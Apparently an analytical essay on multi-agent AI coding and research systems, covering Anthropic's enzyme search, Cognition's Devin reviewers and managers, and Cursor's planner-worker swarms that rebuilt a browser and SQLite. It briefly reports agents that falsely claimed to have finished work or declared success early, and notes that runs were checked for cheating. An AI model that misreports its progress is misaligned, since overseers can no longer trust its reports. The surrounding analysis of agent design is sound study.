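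Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents then searched a huge database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 of these enzymes, selected about 3,500 for closer study and narrowed those to 20. Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that the agents used roughly 210 million tokens in total, an average of about 220,000 per agent.

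One agent found a series of regularly spaced repeats next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. It counted the repeats, measured their spacing, compared the arrangement with known systems and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. It then wrote a report for the biologists, who confirmed in the laboratory that viruses containing the system turn the repeats into short pieces of RNA. The system's function was still unknown when Anthropic announced the discovery.

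A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said Anthropic had found the same enzymes that Mestre's group had been studying for years. The group had not published its work but had shared drafts and analyses with Claude. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre told CNN that some of the work might have reached the model through training, but thought it more plausible that there had been "considerably more prior scientific knowledge and human direction" than Anthropic's account suggested.

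Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed that he had discussed these systems with Mestre's group for years. That is good evidence that others knew about them before Anthropic did, but it has no bearing on how much guidance the agents received. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports two of Mestre's reasons for suspicion about that guidance. The enzymes are rare and their repeats are hard to tell from random DNA, so it seemed surprising that agents had found them so quickly. The agents had also turned to the same 2022 experiment that Mestre's group had analysed.

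Neither reason is very strong. If all 950 agents worked for the full 21 hours, they put in about 20,000 hours in total, which makes the speed less surprising. The experiment recorded the RNA from a microbe infected with the right kind of virus, so anyone studying these repeats would have had a reason to look at it. Mestre also acknowledged that coincidences happen in a field where people do similar things.

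The claim that people contributed a good deal has better support. The biologists chose reverse transcriptases as the target and gave the agents five examples. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that Anthropic's paper had six authors, four of them senior molecular biologists, and that its lead author had worked in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Such people know which families of enzymes have led to useful tools before. They exercised much of the strategic judgement the project required when they chose one of these families, before any agent read a sequence.

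Gustavo Sudre, who works on genomics and AI at King's College London, emphasised instead that the system "had to use its own judgement about what was interesting in the data". Whether he is right depends largely on the exact prompts, which Anthropic's scientists did not describe. If a prompt mentioned repeats near the gene, the agent that found them was carrying out a well-specified check that the biologists had thought of. Otherwise, the agent probably drew on what its model had learned in training about the history of CRISPR.

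In that second case, the result would count against Drexler's expectation that developers will strip away whatever a task doesn't need. Nobody could have known before the search that a worker sorting enzymes would need to recognise a pattern in the neighbouring DNA. Anthropic could test this by rerunning the search without the five examples, or with a prompt from someone who knows no biology, and checking whether any agents still stopped at the repeats.

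## Devin: from sharing all context to a single writer

Programs are more tightly coupled than most research because their parts call each other and share data, so a choice in one file can break another. Cognition, which makes Devin, was thinking of programming when it advised developers in June 2025 against building teams of agents. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), by its co-founder Walden Yan, makes a strong case that workers need to understand the whole task. Ten months later Yan revised the advice, partly because Cognition had found that one kind of agent worked best when it knew almost nothing about the rest of the job.

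### Flappy Bird, divided between two workers

Yan's example is a request to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird through gaps between green pipes. An orchestrator splits the job between two workers. It asks one to build a moving background with green pipes and hit boxes, the areas where the program registers a collision. It asks the other to build a bird that the player can move up and down.

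The first worker misunderstands its brief and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., another game with green pipes. The second builds a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like the original. A third agent must then combine two parts that don't belong together.

Yan recommends giving each agent the full trace of the job so far, not just the original request. Copying the request into both briefs would probably work in this small example, because a model that reads "Flappy Bird" knows what the game looks like. But Yan argues that real jobs rarely consist of one complete message. For example, the user might mention in a third message that the game is for a children's website, and the orchestrator might then find that all the games in the existing project share one scoring module. Both facts affect how a worker should interpret its task, but neither is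 in the original request.

Now suppose both workers receive the full trace. It covers the website and the scoring module, and neither worker copies Super Mario. But the first draws its pipes in coarse pixels while the second draws a smooth cartoon bird. They run at the same time, so neither can see the other's drawings. The trace doesn't help because nobody had chosen a style when the orchestrator divided the work.

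Yan sums this up in the principle that "actions carry implicit decisions". When the first worker draws a pipe, it also decides on a style without announcing it. Workers could also make conflicting, unannounced choices that stop the program from working, such as one measuring the bird's height from the top of the screen and another from the bottom.

### Missing information and choices nobody has made

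The Super Mario background resulted from missing information. The orchestrator knew which game the user wanted but didn't tell the worker clearly, much as the venue worker in the conference example might fail to mention the missing kitchen. A better brief would fix this. Yan argues that the orchestrator should share everything because it can't reliably tell which details a worker will need.

Cognition had run into this problem itself. In 2024, many coding products, including Devin, had a large model describe a change in words and a small model rewrite the file to match. Slight ambiguities in the description often led the small model to make the wrong edit. By the time of Yan's post, products more often used a single model to decide on the edit and make it.

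The clash of styles has a different cause. Nobody has chosen a style when the briefs are written, so longer briefs can't prevent the clash. Someone has to choose before the work starts, the workers have to agree as they go, or somebody has to reconcile the results afterwards. Yan thought that agents in 2025 could not resolve their differences through discussion reliably enough to do better than a single agent. *CooperBench* (2026) supports that view. When two agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 each had to add a feature to the same code, their success rate was only 25%, around 50% lower than when one agent built both features.

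The example is only limited evidence against the weak claim about decomposition. A line in both briefs asking for pixel art would have prevented the clash, and that is much less context than the big picture. But a real program involves thousands of such choices, most of which never matter. The case against narrow briefs is strongest where an orchestrator can't predict which choices will matter.

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *The Specification Gap*, tried to measure the two causes separately. Each task was to write a Python class, a group of functions that share data. Either one agent wrote the whole class, or two agents wrote alternate functions and a program joined their code. Some agents could see the few lines that set up the shared data, and others could not. The table gives the average percentage of tests that the code passed on 50 tasks, across four levels of detail in the instructions.

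| | Set-up code visible | Set-up code hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.3 | 61.1 |
| Two agents | 56.6 | 41.2 |

Hiding the set-up code lowered a single agent's score by 11.2 percentage points. Dividing the work between two agents did somewhat more harm, lowering the score by 15.7 points even when both could see that code.

The size of the second effect is hard to interpret, because Chacón Sartori provoked the conflicts on purpose. One agent was told to store all data as lists and the other to store it as dictionaries, which look up each item by a key. The single agent had no such instruction. Chacón Sartori argues that the penalty isn't an artefact of these instructions, since it persisted when both agents saw the same set-up code and were told to preserve it. But the opposing instructions still applied in that condition. Without them, two copies of one model would probably make the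 same choice quite often, so the experiment measures how much harm conflicting decisions do but not how often they arise.

### One agent in sequence

Yan's preferred remedy in 2025 was a single agent that does the whole job in order. When the agent draws the bird, its context window already contains the pipes and the reasoning that led to them. Yan considered this enough for most jobs, but accepted helpers that only gathered information. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used workers this way then, usually to answer a question about the code and never in parallel with the main agent. The workers in Anthropic's Research feature also only read.

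On very long jobs, a single agent fills its context window. Cognition's solution was to have another model compress the history into key details, events and decisions, and it trained a small model to do this. Yan warns that this is hard to get right. The compressing model must predict which details later steps will need, as an orchestrator must when it writes a brief. MAKER avoided this prediction problem only because the rules of the Towers of Hanoi determine what the next move depends on.

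Planning reduces the problem by settling some choices early. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems*, a write-up of a session with Yan, reports that Devin spends considerable time reading code and planning at the start of a task, and that Yan regards this as a form of context management. An orchestrator with parallel workers could also plan first and put the resulting decisions into every brief, but Yan's principle of implicit decisions implies that a plan will never cover every decision.

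### Several agents, one writer

*Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026), published in April, still advises against having many agents write code in parallel. But Cognition had found arrangements that worked, in which several agents contribute to a task and only one changes the code. Yan describes this as keeping writes "single-threaded".

The single-writer rule follows from the principle about implicit decisions. An agent that edits a file commits the rest of the project to its choices. If an agent only comments on the file, its choices have no effect until the writer acts on them, and the writer can reject any that conflict with its own earlier decisions. The rule is less strict than Yan's advice from 2025 because only the agent whose decisions end up in the program needs full context.

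When Devin finishes a proposed code change, called a pull request, a reviewer agent called Devin Review looks for mistakes and reports them to Devin. Devin corrects the code and the reviewer checks it again, sometimes for several rounds. Yan reports that the reviewer finds an average of two bugs per pull request in Devin's own work. About 58% of them are severe, such as logic errors, unhandled special cases and security holes.

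Cognition found that this works best when the two agents share no context beforehand. The reviewer starts with only the changed lines and looks up whatever else it needs in the code. It doesn't receive the user's request or the reasoning behind Devin's approach. ChatDev, by contrast, gave the customer's request to every role, including the reviewer.

The figures support the modest conclusion that a second pass by an agent with a fresh context finds problems the first agent missed, at least by Cognition's count. Yan does not explain who confirmed that the bugs were real or estimate how many the reviewer overlooked. Yan also gives no numbers for the more interesting claim that a reviewer with shared context does worse. Cognition has watched its system review many pull requests, but it also sells the system, and no one outside the company can check the comparison.

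### Why less context might help a reviewer

Yan offers two explanations. The first is that a reviewer that hasn't seen the user's instructions has to work out what the code does by reading it, and so questions things the writer took for granted. If a user tells Devin to store passwords in an unsafe way, Devin may comply, but a reviewer that has never seen the instruction will treat the result as a security hole. On this explanation, knowing the goal makes the reviewer less effective because it would accept the user's mistakes along with their wishes.

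This independence is limited because the two agents can run on the same model. Yan plays down the risk of shared blind spots, arguing that any common bias comes from training and that training is now of high quality. That argument is not very reassuring, because MAKER's calls also started with fresh contexts, and many of them still misread the same peg in the same way on move 10,241.

The second explanation is the length of the writer's context. After hours of work, its context window holds abandoned ideas, error messages and files that turned out not to matter. Yan argues that models make worse decisions as their context grows, and cites *Context Rot* (2025), a study by Chroma, a company that works on information retrieval for AI applications.

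In one experiment, Chroma tested 18 models on 306 questions about past conversations with a user. The models received either the whole history, which averaged about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant passages, about 300 tokens. Every model did considerably better with the short version. The gap was widest for Claude models, largely because they tended to decline to answer when unsure.

The long version also required the models to find the relevant passages, so that experiment alone doesn't isolate the effect of length. In another experiment, Chroma hid one sentence in a long text, asked about it, and varied only the amount of irrelevant material around it. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the question and the sentence were less similar. Adding a distractor, a sentence that resembled the right answer, lowered accuracy further. For example, when the question was about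 the best writing advice from a college classmate, one distractor gave the best advice from a college professor. A coding agent's history is probably full of similar distractors, such as earlier versions of the function it finally wrote.

The study makes Yan's second explanation plausible but doesn't establish it. Chroma tested recall and copying, not code review, and used models from 2025 or earlier. Yan also attributes the decline to a model's limited number of attention heads, which relate words in its context to each other, but Chroma says it did not investigate the mechanism.

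Cognition could test which explanation matters more by giving some reviewers a two-sentence summary of the user's request, which would tell them the goal without adding much length. If those reviewers missed more bugs than the others, the advantage would come from not knowing the writer's purpose. If they did as well or better, the problem with sharing context would be its volume, and a reviewer might benefit from knowing the goal.

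In either case the reviewer depends on an agent that knows more than it does. The reviewer may flag something the user deliberately asked for, or suggest work outside the task. Devin uses its knowledge of the user's instructions to decide which comments to act on. Yan writes that if Devin didn't do this, the two agents could get stuck in a loop or disobey the user. The reviewer is good evidence for the weak claim, to the extent that a vendor's report can be, but it is no evidence for the strong claim.

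### The adviser that receives everything

Cognition made the opposite choice for another helper, which Yan calls a "smart friend". A small, cheap model does the work and can consult a larger one when it gets stuck. In an experiment that began in October 2025, Cognition used its own SWE-1.5 as the small model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the larger one.

A small model that needs advice is often a poor judge of what is relevant. Yan recommends that it send a copy of its full context, rather than only the facts it thinks are relevant, and ask something broad, such as "what should I do?", so that the adviser can identify the problem itself. The adviser also has to recognise when something is missing from that context. If the small model never opened an important file, the adviser will often make up a theory about it, when it should tell the small model to read the file and ask again.

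The difference between the two helpers seems to depend on how easily someone can select what each one needs. A reviewer needs the changed lines and the code around them, which a program can supply without understanding the task. An adviser needs whatever explains why the work has stalled, and the agent choosing the material may not know what that is. Sending everything makes the context long, but it avoids relying on the weaker model to choose. Chroma's 300-token prompts also relied on someone who knew the questions to pick out the passages.

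The experiment with SWE-1.5 didn't work well. Yan admits the model was too weak to know when to ask for help and what to ask, and its successor, SWE-1.6, was better but still not good enough. This admission is more credible than the success stories, because Cognition develops these models itself and had a reason to present them favourably. The arrangement did help on the hardest problems when both models were strong, as with Claude and GPT, though Yan again gives no measurements.

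Cognition has since also tried putting the stronger model in charge. *Devin Fusion* describes a product of the same name that runs a main agent on a leading model alongside a cheaper "sidekick", each with its own context. In October 2026 Cognition added Claude Haiku 5.5 to the models available as sidekicks.

### Managers that know too little

Since March 2026, Devin has also been able to act as an orchestrator. In Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026), one Devin divides a job and assigns the pieces to others, each on its own virtual machine. The workers start with a "clean slate", without the orchestrator's history, but the orchestrator can send them corrections while they work. It can also read their full traces afterwards, whereas Anthropic's research orchestrator sees mostly handoffs.

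These workers can write code at the same time, but in the jobs Cognition suggests, the single-writer rule still holds for each part of the code. One job is to replace an icon library throughout a website, with a separate worker for each independent part. Another is to check every page of an application in a new colour scheme. The tasks are loosely coupled, and the most important decision, which icons or colours to use, is made before the work is divided.

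One of three problems Yan reports with early managers is that they gave overly detailed instructions, which backfired when they didn't know the codebase well. A manager that had only skimmed a project might tell a worker to add a function to a particular file, when the worker would have seen on opening the file that a similar function already existed elsewhere. A less detailed brief would have let the worker use what it could find out for itself.

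The managers also wrote briefs as if workers had the same context. For example, an orchestrator may refer to a file it has just read as if the worker had read it too. Finally, workers didn't normally report important discoveries to the manager, so it couldn't pass them on to the other workers. Yan attributes this to models not having been trained in settings that required such messages. Each problem needed dedicated work, and Cognition was still improving on all of them in April.

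To avoid these mistakes, an orchestrator has to understand the goal and the state of the job, and also keep track of what each worker knows and needs to be told. In the jxnl.co session, Yan said that good human collaborators keep track of this all the time and that language models had not mastered it. This skill covers one small part of strategic awareness, since it involves modelling what other agents know about a shared task, but not what they want or what power they have.

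Letting workers contact each other directly did not solve the problem. On Latent Space's podcast *The Age of Async Agents*, with Yan as a guest, Cognition reported that giving Devins a tool to message any other Devin produced chaos. In everyday use, the company still had one Devin divide the work and the others carry it out in relative isolation.

The podcast also describes Cognition's attempts to build products entirely from AI-written code, which was merged automatically without review, so nobody oversaw the whole project. By late 2025, this worked for about two weeks. After that, changing the colour of one button might require edits in ten places, because the project contained ten slightly different versions of it. Each version presumably worked when an agent wrote it. The story illustrates implicit decisions better than the Flappy Bird example does, because nobody planning the product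 on the first day could have listed every element that agents would later duplicate. But Cognition didn't test whether better-informed agents would have avoided the duplicates without reviews, so the story doesn't show whether reviews were needed or better information would have been enough.

By November 2026 Cognition was selling longer-lived orchestrators called Devin Bots, which manage teams of Devins for days or weeks (Shao, 2026, *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent*). A user can ask for an Android version of an iPhone app, and the Bot will divide up the work and keep the new version up to date as the original changes. According to Cognition, a Bot remembers context across weeks and contacts a person when it needs a decision.

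## Cursor's planners and workers: a browser and a database

Devin's single-writer rule keeps agents from making conflicting choices in the same code. Cursor had hundreds of agents write to one program at the same time, and told most of them almost nothing about the rest of the project. Yan argues that every edit carries implicit decisions, so such a project should end up with many contradictions. Some of Cursor's projects did, and the company spent the first half of 2026 looking for a better way to organise the agents.

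Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, describes the work in three posts from that year. The first two are about a web browser. The third is about a much better experiment, in which Cursor had an old and a new version of its system rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program.

### Four teams for one browser

Lin began in late 2025 with a single agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. It wrote a plan for a browser engine, the part of a browser that turns a page's code into what the user sees, and Lin kept telling it to continue. In *Towards self-driving codebases* (2026), Lin reports that the agent lost track of what it was doing, announced success far too early and got stuck on details. But it wrote good code in small pieces, so Lin looked for ways to divide the job.

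The first team had no orchestrator. All the agents had the same role, and a shared file listed what each of them was doing. An agent was supposed to lock the file against changes by other agents, claim a task and then release the lock. But agents held the lock too long, failed to release it or changed the file without holding it. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that 20 agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

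Cursor then removed the lock and rejected an agent's change if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents picked small, safe changes, and none of them took on the difficult parts of the browser. Lin blames the lack of hierarchy, though Anthropic later had more success without an orchestrator when its agents built a C compiler.

For the second team, Cursor separated the roles. A planner wrote out the whole approach, an executor was responsible for carrying it out and gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided afterwards whether to start another round. This solved many of the coordination problems. But each round took as long as its slowest worker, and the plan, like ReWOO's, was written at the start and could not change when a worker discovered something unexpected.

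The third design merged planner and executor into one agent that ran continuously, planned as it went and didn't wait for all its workers. To keep it from drifting, Cursor had it rewrite its notes instead of adding to them, and summarise its history when its context window filled up. Cursor also dropped the judge. After a while the agent began to pause at random, stopped creating workers, wrote code itself and claimed to have finished when it hadn't. Lin concludes that it had too many jobs, including exploring the code, planning, assigning tasks, reviewing, merging and deciding when to stop.

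In the final design, a *root planner* is responsible for the user's entire request and writes no code. When part of the job is big enough, a planner creates a *subplanner* that is responsible for only that part and can create subplanners of its own. Workers carry out the individual tasks. Cursor had tried an integrator, an agent that checked and merged the workers' code, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to queue for it.

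Lin's history is based on observation and, apart from the estimate about locks, includes no measurements of the abandoned designs. Cursor also changed models during this period, from Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.1 and then GPT-5.2, so some of the improvement may have come from the models.

### What a browser worker knew

*Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) shows a screen from a run devoted to CSS, the language that sets the fonts, colours and layout of web pages. Nine planners had 111 tasks in progress. Under the root planner, for example, one subplanner was responsible for reading style sheets and another for working out which parts of a page a style applies to. Workers had much narrower tasks, such as fixing how the program handles CSS namespaces, which are labels that keep identical names apart.

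A worker with that task gets its own copy of the project's code. It makes the change and writes one handoff to the planner that requested the work. The handoff covers what the worker did and any concerns, surprises or departures from the brief, so the planner can adjust its next tasks. Workers don't communicate with each other, and Lin describes them as "unaware of the larger system".

That description is a little too strong, because a worker could read the whole browser's code in its own copy. The project also included the official specifications of the web, which agents cited in their comments on the code. Lin recalls that one agent borrowed QuickJS, an existing engine for JavaScript (the programming language of web pages), rather than wait for the agents that were still writing one. Lin doesn't say whether this agent was a worker or a planner, but both had access to the same files. Cursor's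 workers therefore lacked task context at the start but could often find it when they needed it, much like Devin's reviewer.

### How good the browser was

At the project's peak, about 2,000 agents ran at once, roughly 300 to a machine, and each machine had its own instructions for part of the browser. The system ran for about a week without human help. Lin could stop a run but not redirect it. The agents wrote more than a million lines of code and at times made about 1,000 *commits*, or saved sets of changes, per hour.

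Outside programmers were soon disappointed. embedding-shapes (2026), in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, checked the last 100 commits and found none that compiled, meaning that none could be turned into a working program. Cursor had decided to tolerate errors because, when it required every commit to be perfect, one typo could stop the whole project, and many agents would abandon their tasks and get in each other's way trying to fix it. Lin says that errors stayed few and steady, but also that such a system needs a final clean-up before release, and Cursor evidently published the code without one.

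Within days Cursor had repaired the code and added instructions for building the browser. Willison got it to run and described the results in a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026). Google's home page and Willison's own blog were legible and mostly correct, with obvious faults such as a huge plus sign near Google's search button. JavaScript did not work yet, because an agent had switched it off while others were building the engine. Sharon Goldman reported in Fortune that Jonas Nelle, another Cursor engineer, said the browser was no reason to delete Chrome (*Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, 2026).

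The structure of the code was worse than the screenshots suggested. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gives it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of the systems the firm has measured. Changing it would take about four times as long as changing a good codebase. It scored 2.1 out of 5 for architecture because its components were too entangled to work on separately. The firm sells the software that produced these scores, so it benefits from finding problems. Still, tangled code is what one would expect when thousands of agents make choices without knowing about each other's, although a single agent can write it too.

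embedding-shapes then built a competing browser with one agent in three days. According to Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, it displays pages with HTML and CSS using 20,000 lines of code and no outside Rust packages (Rust is the programming language that both projects used). A person directed that agent, so this is not a clean comparison between one agent and thousands. But it does suggest that displaying simple pages required only a small fraction of the code that Cursor's agents wrote.

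Lin attributes several of the browser's problems to the instructions. Agents told to implement the web's specifications spent a lot of effort on obscure features. They neglected speed until Cursor demanded it and enforced time limits. They also used outside libraries for parts they were supposed to write themselves, because nobody had listed which libraries were off limits. An early version, meant to work without JavaScript, had a structure that could not grow into a full browser. These are gaps in goal understanding, and they affected the root planner as much as the workers, because Lin had not told either what was expected.

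### Split-brain design and its remedies

By July, Lin had also found a serious fault in how the agents were organised. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* calls it *split-brain design*, in which two planners that don't know about each other build the same thing in different ways.

Suppose one subplanner in a database project handles sorting and another handles indexes, which help the database find rows quickly. Both need a rule for whether the number 9 comes before the word "apple". If each has a worker write its own rule, the two rules may differ, and the same query could then return rows in a different order depending on whether it uses an index. This could happen even if both workers followed their briefs, because the orchestrator's job was divided among planners that each had information about only their own part.

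Cursor's first fix was to change the planners' prompts. Planners must now make design decisions themselves instead of delegating them, and they must ensure that no two tasks they hand out require deciding the same question. In the example, the planner above both subplanners would decide the order of numbers and words before creating either subplanner.

Planners that know about each other can also clash by repeatedly reversing each other's changes to the same files. To address this, Cursor introduced shared design documents in which agents record their decisions. Code that depends on a decision refers to the document, and the compiler checks that reference whenever an agent builds the program. If two planners unknowingly record contradictory decisions, an agent called a reconciler merges the documents, and the result reaches the affected code through the references.

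Another addition, the Field Guide, is a folder that the agents write and maintain. Every agent receives the folder's index page at the start, so a line limit keeps the page short. Lin thinks surprises are most worth recording, since a model can't learn permanently from what happens during a run. For example, if an agent discovers that a test fails for a reason unrelated to the code, a line in the guide can save the next agent from repeating the search.

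Cursor also let workers make changes outside their tasks. Models had learned from working on people's projects to leave central code alone, even when it needed to change. An agent that considers such a change worthwhile can now make it and leave a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old version then stops compiling, and the agents working on that code see the error, read the comment and adapt it.

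Cursor changed other things at the same time. Workers that had a *merge conflict*, where two agents have changed the same lines, tended to overwrite the other agent's work or give up their own, so a neutral agent now resolves these conflicts. Another agent splits up files that have grown too large. Cursor also tried reviewers that saw a worker's full transcript, only its output or only the code. Lin found that different kinds of reviewers caught different mistakes, but gives no figures that could test Cognition's claim that reviewers do better with less context.

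### Rebuilding SQLite from its manual

To test the new system, Cursor gave the agents SQLite's 835-page manual and had them write the whole database in Rust. They had no access to the internet or to SQLite's source code, its tests or a working copy of it. Cursor graded the results with sqllogictest, a set of millions of database queries with known answers, and never told the agents that the test existed. People then checked the code and the logs of each run for cheating.

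A database is hard to build from narrow briefs because its parts are tightly coupled. The code that interprets a query, the code that plans how to answer it and the code that stores the data must all treat numbers, text and missing values the same way.

Cursor ran the old and new systems with the same time budget and four combinations of models: GPT-5.5 in both roles, Grok 4.5 in both roles, Opus 4.8 as the planner with the cheaper Composer 2.5 as the worker, and Fable 5 as the planner with Composer 2.5 as the worker.

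| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Score at four hours, all four combinations | 11–77% | 73–85% |
| Merge conflicts, Grok 4.5 | over 70,000 in under two hours | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file, Grok 4.5 | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages of code, Grok 4.5 | 54 | 9 |
| Lines of engine code, Fable 5 and Composer 2.5 | 64,305 | 9,908 |
| Lines of engine code, Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5 | 19,013 | 4,645 |

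Every run of the new system eventually passed the entire test. The old system also did better in the end than the table shows, with its Fable 5 run reaching 100% and its Opus 4.8 run reaching 97%. Split-brain design evidently didn't prevent the old system from building a database that gives correct answers, but it made the code much larger. The old Fable 5 run had more than six times as much code as the new one, and the old Grok 4.5 run had three separate packages for SQL, the database query language.

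The conflict counts come only from Grok 4.5, the one combination in which the old system became so unmanageable that Cursor paused it. By then it had made 68,000 commits, about 70 times as many as the new system in the same period, and Lin suspects that most of them came from agents undoing and redoing each other's work. Lin had reported few conflicts on the browser and doesn't explain the difference. A browser may be easier to divide, or GPT-5.2 may have planned better than Grok 4.5.

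Cursor also wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol but left it out after it went into runaway spirals, which Lin attributes to the model's sensitivity to exact prompt wording. The new system's perfect record therefore covers only the models that suited its prompts.

A database could also get a perfect score and still be one that few people could use. SQLite's *About Sqllogictest* explains that the test checks only whether answers are correct, not speed, concurrency or *transactions* (groups of changes that must all succeed or all fail together). Cursor published the code from one further run, which used Opus 4.8 in every role. *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026) notes that this version has no command-line tool and no lock to stop two programs from changing the same file at once. This version also has about 200,000 lines of Rust, compared with 4,645 in the table. Unless the runs differed enormously, Lin's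 count of engine code probably leaves out a lot.

### Did workers get part of the big picture back?

Some of the remedies do give workers more task context. The Field Guide gives every worker a record of what earlier agents found surprising. A design document explains why the code a worker sees looks the way it does, and a comment on an outside change explains why that code has stopped compiling.

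This is still far less than the big picture. The guide has to be short, and workers need the rest only when they touch the code it concerns. An agent that changes central code doesn't have to know which other tasks depend on it, because the affected agents find out when their own code fails to compile. Yan doubted that an orchestrator could tell in advance which details a worker would need. Cursor's design partly avoids that problem because workers can find the details through the code as they work.

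The first remedy instead reduces what workers need to know about the alternatives, because they now make fewer design decisions. None of the remedies involves telling a worker what the database is for, though a worker can easily guess this from a file full of SQL.

The results are compatible with the weak claim, and they are stronger evidence than the parallel searches of Claude Research or Kimi because the tasks were tightly coupled. But Cursor introduced all the changes together, along with new reviewers and a new system for storing code, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Lin suspects that the stacked reviews did a lot to keep quality high, and the reviews have little to do with what workers are told. Cursor could find out more by repeating a run without the Field Guide, or by letting only planners read the design documents. If conflicts stayed low, workers would hardly have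 needed the extra context.

Split-brain design is more relevant to the strong claim. A subplanner with only part of the goal is a step towards a system in which no agent sees the whole goal, and Cursor got duplicated work when subplanners didn't know about each other's decisions. Cursor responded by having the planner above them settle shared questions and by giving all planners access to the same documents. The root planner owned the entire request throughout, so Cursor never tested whether a group of planners could manage without a root planner.

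Lin also suspects that the division helps mainly by keeping each agent's context small, and less by allowing parallel work. The behaviour of the overloaded executor in the browser project fits this explanation, but it remains a guess because Cursor reports no attempt to have a single agent build the database with the same budget.

### Cheap workers under expensive planners

All the combinations got the same score, but the most expensive cost almost eight times as much as the cheapest. The figures for workers come from Lin, and the total costs of the Grok 4.5 and Fable 5 runs come from The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

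| Planner | Worker | Total cost | Cost of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 | $411 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 | not reported |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 | $9,373 |

In the cheapest run, the Opus 4.8 planners produced a small fraction of the tokens but accounted for about two-thirds of the bill. Lin concludes that a large job needs the best models at only a few points, such as when dividing the goal and making the main design decisions. Once a planner has turned an ambiguous goal into detailed instructions, cheaper models only have to follow them.

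The experiment supports this less well than the prices suggest. Composer 2.5 is cheap, but The Decoder puts it at the level of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on benchmarks, and reports that Cursor based it on Kimi K2.5, the model behind Moonshot's swarm. Żywot and colleagues' experiment with very small workers was a harder test of whether good planning can make up for limited ability. Cursor also didn't try Composer 2.5 as a planner, so the runs can't show that an expensive planner was necessary. Lin hopes to test every combination later. Cursor sells Composer 2.5, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

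GPT-5.5's workers cost 23 times as much as Composer's, in large part because the GPT-5.5 run used more tokens. The Decoder attributes the gap almost entirely to price per token, but by its own figures that run used 14.7 billion tokens and the Opus 4.8 run used 2.6 billion.

The difference between the two runs with Composer 2.5 may have more to do with briefs. The Fable 5 planner used far fewer tokens than the Opus 4.8 planner and cost slightly less, even though each token cost about twice as much. But its workers used several times as many tokens as those under Opus 4.8. Since the Opus 4.8 planner cost $928, the workers under Fable 5 must have cost more than $1,300.

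Perhaps Fable 5 wrote shorter briefs and left more for the workers to figure out. If so, saving tokens on planning ended up costing more money. Fable 5 may also have planned a more elaborate database, since the finished engine had about twice as many lines. It was also quick, passing about two-thirds of the test in the first hour. Lin doesn't say what caused the difference, and with one run of each combination, it could also be chance. Comparing the briefs in the two logs would be an easy check on the first explanation.

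### A goal that came with a manual

Before Cursor's agents started, SQLite's developers had decided what the database should do and described it in 835 pages. *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* argues that this makes the experiment unlike most product development, where the hard part is finding out what to build. The planners still had to design the database's internal structure and divide the work, whereas in MAKER people had supplied the method for solving the puzzle. The browser's specifications were also detailed, but they didn't cover which features mattered most or how fast a page should load.

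Cursor withheld SQLite's source code during the run, but that code is public and the models had probably seen it in training. A worker with a narrow brief to write part of the storage system could therefore draw on some memory of SQLite's own code. A database with an unfamiliar design and an equally good manual would be a better test of what workers can do with a brief alone.

Lin accepts the point about the goal and expects good descriptions of what people want to become the scarce resource in software engineering. Cursor's later products are for jobs in which that description keeps changing. Lindh's *Introducing Projects* describes a coordinator that keeps track of a project for months and delegates tasks to thousands of workers. Since November 2026, several people have been able to share a project, each with their own coordinator. In one example from Khandelwal's *Cursor Projects is now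 multiplayer*, an engineer adds customer reviews to a product page while a designer is changing the page's layout. Their coordinators are supposed to notice the overlap and agree on a plan before either builds the wrong thing.

These projects have a shared store of documents, where any agent can look up a decision that someone made in a different chat. Workers can therefore find out more about the goal than the browser's workers could, but they still have to realise there is something to look up. Cursor has not published a comparison showing how often they do.

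## Parallel agents without an orchestrator: Anthropic's C compiler

In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. Unlike Cursor's system, his had no root planner responsible for the user's entire request. No agent divided the goal, assigned tasks or combined the results, so the information an orchestrator normally keeps must have been stored elsewhere. Even so, after two weeks the compiler could build a working version of the Linux operating system.

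### How an agent found its next task

As Carlini explains in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, each agent ran in an endless loop of sessions. Every session began with an empty context window and a prompt containing the whole problem. In the prompt, Carlini asked the agent to break the problem into small pieces, track its work, decide what to do next and continue until the result was perfect.

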